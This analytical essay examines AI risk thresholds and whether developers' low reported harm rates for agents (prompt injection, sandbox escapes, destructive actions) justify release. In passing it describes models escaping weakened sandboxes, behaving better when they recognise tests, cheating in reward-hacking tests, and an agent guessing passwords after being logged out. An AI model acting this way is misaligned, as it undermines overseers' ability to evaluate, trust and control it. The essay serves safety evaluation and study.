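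Other industries already use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation limit and the British nuclear limits on the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. British regulators treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must keep reducing a risk that falls between two such limits until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

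The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern what society cares about. A capability threshold can be too strict, because a dangerous-sounding ability may do little harm if few criminals have access to the model or if defences are good. It can also be too lenient if there are many attackers. Expressing different risks in one unit, such as expected deaths, would help a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide that a risk is acceptable after estimating it.

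The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. There have been few large incidents, and companies and governments each hold only part of the information. A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes one easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, but the regulator would face the same lack of data.

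They conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding on a release. A risk estimate should inform that decision without settling it. For example, exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or run more tests. This compromise seems right for catastrophes, but less clearly so for deletions and hijacked sessions, which are common enough for a developer to count.

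Agent developers also can't simply copy the aviation and nuclear figures. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Limits also differ in the range of harms they cover. American regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same overall. An agent developer that set separate limits for data leaks, deletions and unauthorised payments would likewise have to check their combined total.

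Capability thresholds also pose a measurement problem, because many companies describe them only in words. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with biological weapons, are still too vague to enforce consistently.

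Many developers also judge a model's risk by how much it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for choosing different baselines, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. If the baseline is the company's previous model, small increases can accumulate. If a company allows each model to cause 10 percent more harm than the last, the model ten releases after the first could cause about 2.6 times as much harm as the first (1.1¹⁰) without breaking the company's rule.

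Anterola and colleagues recently tried to convert the companies' wording into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They adjust the result for how widely the company releases the model. Their comparison shows why a common unit would help. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

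Their results also support the objection about unreliable estimates. They start from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. They measure ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they say does not directly estimate success in real crime. The success probabilities, numbers of attacks and adjustments for release are their own illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to propose any number.

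## Does reading these rates as absolute assume calibration?

The frameworks and laws described above set no limit on how often an agent may delete data or obey a hidden instruction. Even so, developers sometimes describe their agents' harm rates as low. A critic could object as follows.

1. Developers sometimes treat the size of a harm rate, and not only its change since the last model, as a reason to accept a model.
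2. The size of a test rate tells us about real risk only if we know how it relates to what happens in deployment.
3. Nobody has shown that relationship for agents in public use.
4. Developers who accept an agent because its rate is low are therefore relying on an undemonstrated assumption.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But developers base conclusions on the size of a rate less often than the critic might expect, and an uncalibrated rate can be useful in several ways.

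### What developers write

The table below compares some of the developers' statements, most of which come from system cards and company posts. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the Gemini 3 claim comes from VentureBeat's comparison of developers.

| Model and statement | What it describes | How the developer uses it | What that use requires |
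|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: "absolute rates remain low" | Coding agents going beyond the user's intent | To qualify an increase | A known link to customers' use, and a standard for "low" |
| GPT-5.6: "meets our safety bar" | Sexual content in ChatGPT, forecast at 0.07% | To accept an increase | A calibrated forecast for ChatGPT, and a stated bar |
| GPT-5.6: "8.6 out of every 100,000 production conversation turns" | Harassment in ChatGPT | To forecast a deployment rate | A calibrated forecast for ChatGPT |
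| GPT-5.6: "not representative of average production traffic" | Errors on challenging prompts | To disclaim the absolute reading | A test that ranks models correctly |
| Opus 4.5: a 1% success rate is "meaningful risk" | Injection in the browser | To warn users | Attacks common enough to matter |
| Opus 5: "a narrow band of low absolute rates" | Injection in coding | To qualify a higher rate than two other Claude models | A known link to customers' use, and a standard for "low" |
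| Opus 5.5: 3.3%, against 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 | Reaching outside a sandbox | To compare models | A test that ranks models correctly |
| GPT-6 Astra: "roughly half as many flags" | Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | To claim better alignment | A monitor that works equally well on both models |
| Gemini 3: stronger resistance, no figure | Injection | To claim progress | A test that ranks models correctly |

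Developers tend to call a rate low when the new model compares badly with another one. OpenAI called rates low for GPT-5.6 when its agents overstepped more often than GPT-5.5's and when its forecast for sexual content rose by 40 percent. OpenAI also played down a predicted rise in fabricated facts because the overall rate was "very low". Anthropic called the rate low for Opus 5, which resisted coding attacks slightly less well than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

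GPT-6 Astra compared well with Sol, and OpenAI makes mostly relative claims about it in its safety overview. OpenAI says that Astra is more robust to prompt injection and less likely to take destructive actions, but doesn't name an acceptable level for either. This pattern is the best evidence for the critic's view of how developers reason. A comparison that favours the old model can't justify releasing the new one, so the developer has to appeal to the size of the rate.

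The clearest example is the forecast for sexual content. OpenAI calls the increase notable, but says that the absolute rate is low, meets its safety bar and doesn't materially change the model's overall risk. It doesn't say what the bar is. If the true rate were twice the forecast of 0.07 percent, the model would still meet a bar of 0.2 percent but would fail one of 0.1 percent.

OpenAI also mentions a safety bar for its challenging prompts, after warning that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. Both statements can be true if the bar is a pass mark for that test. A driving examiner can fail anyone who makes more than a certain number of mistakes without claiming to forecast accidents.

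The card's introduction lists the six points OpenAI considers most important, including that "absolute rates remain low" for agents. OpenAI doesn't explain until much later that its agent figures come from its own staff's work and don't directly measure the safety of external use. Someone who reads only the introduction will probably think "low" describes the rates when customers use the agents.

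How low a rate looks can also depend on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, with thinking on and no safeguards, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. But those successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 7 for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's phrase "low absolute rates" fits the share of attempts much better than the share of scenarios.

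However, Anthropic's overall risk verdicts don't closely follow its rates, which counts against the critic. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Opus 5 to be very low. Its monitoring had found attempts to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single model outputs). In September, Anthropic also reported a rate below 0.01 percent for Mythos 5.1, but raised its verdict to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Help Net Security reports rates on the sandbox test of 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos 5.2 to be low as well, despite the nearly sevenfold fall in this rate.

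In its post on Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that it shares its results "to demonstrate progress", not to claim that the problem is solved, and that a 1 percent attack success rate is still a meaningful risk. But it also says that the improvements informed its decision to open its Chrome extension to everyone on its Max plan. Whether a 1 percent rate is a meaningful risk also depends on deployment, since the rate would be harmless if no web page contained an attack. But a developer needs less evidence to warn users than to reassure them, because users who are wrongly reassured may lose their data, while a needless warning only inconveniences them.

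Some readers treat the rates as absolute on their own, as The Decoder did in its headline about Opus 5's browser results. In the same article, The Decoder noted that OpenAI had admitted prompt injection might never be fully solved.

### Comparisons need only the right order

A customer choosing between two models needs only a correct ranking, and Anthropic's sandbox test is useful for that. It covers more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping, so Mythos 5.2's escape rate of 3.1 percent is clearly not a forecast for ordinary work. Help Net Security reports a rate of 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. That is about 700 escapes, compared with about 56 for Mythos 5.2, so the newer model is far better on this test. Opus 5.5, at 3.3 percent, escaped only about four more times than Mythos 5.2, a difference that chance could easily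 produce.

Evaluation awareness can also change how models rank, so a large gap between them is much safer to rely on than a small one. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the other recent Claude models (except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model), and Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaved well whenever it recognised the test, and that the other models never recognised it. Mythos 5.2 would then be as prone to escape as Mythos 5 if it had recognised about 92 percent of the scenarios, and as prone as Opus 5.5 if it had recognised only 6 percent.

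A ranking can also be wrong if the test is harder for one model than for another. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the other models on the IPI benchmark, because the attacks came from a competition that had used it as a target. Its rate is therefore probably too high relative to the others.

A model that ranks well on one hazard may not rank well on another. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8 percent of tasks in a reward-hacking test, compared with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* rightly concludes that performance can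 vary greatly with the type of test. Two models from the same company also may not be equally safe.

Even a correct ranking can't show whether total harm will fall, because use may grow. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. If people then used the extension more than 7.6 times as much, and met attacks at the same rate, the total number of hijacks would rise.

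### Hard tests as upper bounds

A test could show that a risk is small without being calibrated, provided it is harder than real use. If real attacks never succeed more often than those in the test, then

expected hijacks ≤ attacks encountered × test rate

Anthropic gives some grounds for reading its adaptive tests like this, since it describes their conditions as "a deliberately permissive threat model".

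With probes enabled, 0.18 percent of the coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. If Anthropic knew that its customers' agents would meet at most 10,000 attacks next year, it could expect no more than 18 hijacks. Without such a figure, it would have to assume that every session contains an attack. For 50 million sessions, the upper bound would then be 90,000 hijacks, which might be correct but is too loose to be reassuring.

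The bound can also fail when attackers improve. OpenAI built GPT-Red after its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which were then too easy to provide a bound. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist Zico Kolter warns that attackers have begun using long, code-like passages that models mistake for instructions. A low rate on older attacks doesn't limit how often the newer ones will succeed.

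The length of the task also matters. Suppose an agent has at most a 0.1 percent chance of destroying data in a ten-minute test. If a job lasts fifty times as long and each ten-minute period carries the same independent chance, the upper limit for the whole job is about 5 percent. The real chance could be higher if the agent loses track of its instructions as the job goes on.

For harms that take skill, a test may give only a lower bound. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because longer runs, different prompts or better supporting software could reveal further capabilities. A model that fails to complete a supply-chain attack in a short test might manage it with more time, even if it is no more likely to try.

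Finally, a model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI says that if a model reasons openly about how a test will be graded or monitored, readers can treat the result much like one from a test the model saw during training. A low rate from such a test doesn't set an upper bound on the rate in real use.

Reading these rates as upper bounds is most convincing for short tasks and for attackers who can't study the product. It is much less convincing for destructive actions, because a bound covers only the hazards tested. For example, OpenAI's test of conflicting edits gave no upper bound on how often an agent might delete a home directory.

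### Thresholds as tripwires

A threshold can also serve as a tripwire, where a score above it prompts the developer to investigate or add safeguards. For this use, the test only has to be stable and give higher scores as the danger grows, so its scores don't have to equal probabilities of harm.

OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" in roughly this way for biological risk. It gave the GPT-5.6 models four tests of laboratory knowledge and based the thresholds on experts' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5 percent on virology questions, above the threshold of 31 percent, and 43.5 percent on published laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54 percent. The models exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated all the models as having High capability as a precaution, even though two of the tests may have become too easy. These tests measure ability, but a developer could set a similar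 threshold for a rate of destructive actions. A false alarm would lead to extra safeguards or a delay, which is usually less harmful than missing a real danger.

A score that crosses a threshold can still be difficult to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training could run a simulated social media influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

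In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic had drawn a firmer conclusion from a test of this kind. A similar version of that model had median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios, and Anthropic judged it well below the capability needed to run such an operation by itself. Anthropic thus took a lower score as reassuring without taking a higher one as proof of danger.

A low score can legitimately be treated as stronger evidence than a high one. If simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones, a model that can't influence them is unlikely to influence real people, but a model that can may still fail outside the test. Anthropic would then need to replace the saturated test with a harder one, because otherwise no score could trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic's scores keep rising and the company then relies on its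 judgement, and he asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

A score below the threshold doesn't show that the risk is low. The model may have behaved better because it detected the test, or the test may leave out the most important hazard. Incidents can also increase tenfold as use grows, even if the test rate stays the same. A developer that cites a score below the threshold to justify release is again treating the size of the rate as a measure of risk.

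The tripwire reading doesn't fit xAI's former limits either. xAI required a model to lie less than half the time in its honesty test before release, rather than only promising to review a model that lied too often.

### A rate as one input

A developer can also combine a test rate with other evidence in a risk model. The test rate then doesn't have to match the deployment rate, but the developer needs to know how to convert one into the other and how far off the final estimate may be.

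To test for gender bias in chat, OpenAI gives the model more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. It then divides the result by 10 to estimate how often answers to users with typically male and female names differ in a harmful way. OpenAI doesn't report in the card how it checked the divisor. Even if 10 was right for an older model, it will be right for a new one only if its bias has changed by the same proportion on hard and ordinary prompts.

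An estimate for agents needs several conversions, and their errors multiply. Suppose a developer knows the success rate of real attacks to within a factor of 3, the number of attacks to within a factor of 10, and the share that gets past its safeguards to within a factor of 3. If all three errors point the same way, the estimate could be off by a factor of 90. If they are independent, a more realistic combined factor is

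exp(√[(ln 3)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 3)²]) ≈ 16

Knowing the exact number of attacks would reduce the combined factor to about 5, while knowing the exact success rate would reduce it only to about 13. In this example, the developer would learn far more by measuring exposure than by running more injection tests.

However, the errors may not be independent. If a model behaves well when it detects a test, both the bare model and its safeguards could look better than they are.

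Anthropic changed its verdict between July and September because it gave more weight to the incidents than to the monitored rate, which stayed below 0.01 percent. Using a rate as one input among several is sensible and doesn't assume calibration. But Anthropic expresses the result as "low" or "very low", so outsiders can't tell how much the rate contributed or check the estimate later.

### What the evidence covers

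The critic's claim about missing evidence applies to agents, and much less to ChatGPT. Most of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT were within a factor of two of the observed rate, so the method behind its GPT-5.6 figures for harassment and sexual content has some track record. But these forecasts only predict how often an automated grader will flag replies. OpenAI says the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours, and it doesn't estimate how many people a flagged reply would harm.

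There is less evidence for agents. OpenAI's closest check covers only its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the text of the card gives no figures for it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published both a forecast for customers' agents and the rate that followed. Data on actual losses are even scarcer because the public reports don't include the number of sessions.

Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01 percent doesn't fill this gap. It comes from internal traffic, which Anthropic says includes some evaluation transcripts, and it counts completions instead of sessions. If a session had 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01 percent chance of such an attempt, about 2 percent of sessions would contain at least one. The figure also measures behaviour rather than damage. In one case, the monitoring caught an early version of Opus 5 guessing passwords after someone had accidentally logged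 it out of a service. Such an attempt could do no harm or give the agent access to private data, depending on the service and whether a guess worked.

The critic's conclusion therefore applies only when a developer calls an agent's harm rate low and means that customers face little risk, without giving a justified upper bound or a risk model. Even then, the assumption behind the statement may be true. OpenAI's remark about GPT-5.6 comes closest to this case, though the company also advised users to supervise the agent.

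OpenAI may soon be able to test this assumption. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use involving tools. It could now compare the rate of flags in its replayed coding tasks with the rate among customers doing similar work. To measure harm as well, it would have to ask a random sample of users about any losses, including users whose sessions the monitor hadn't flagged. The sample would need to be very large, because if one unflagged session in 100,000 ended in a serious loss, checking 300,000 of them would find only about three.
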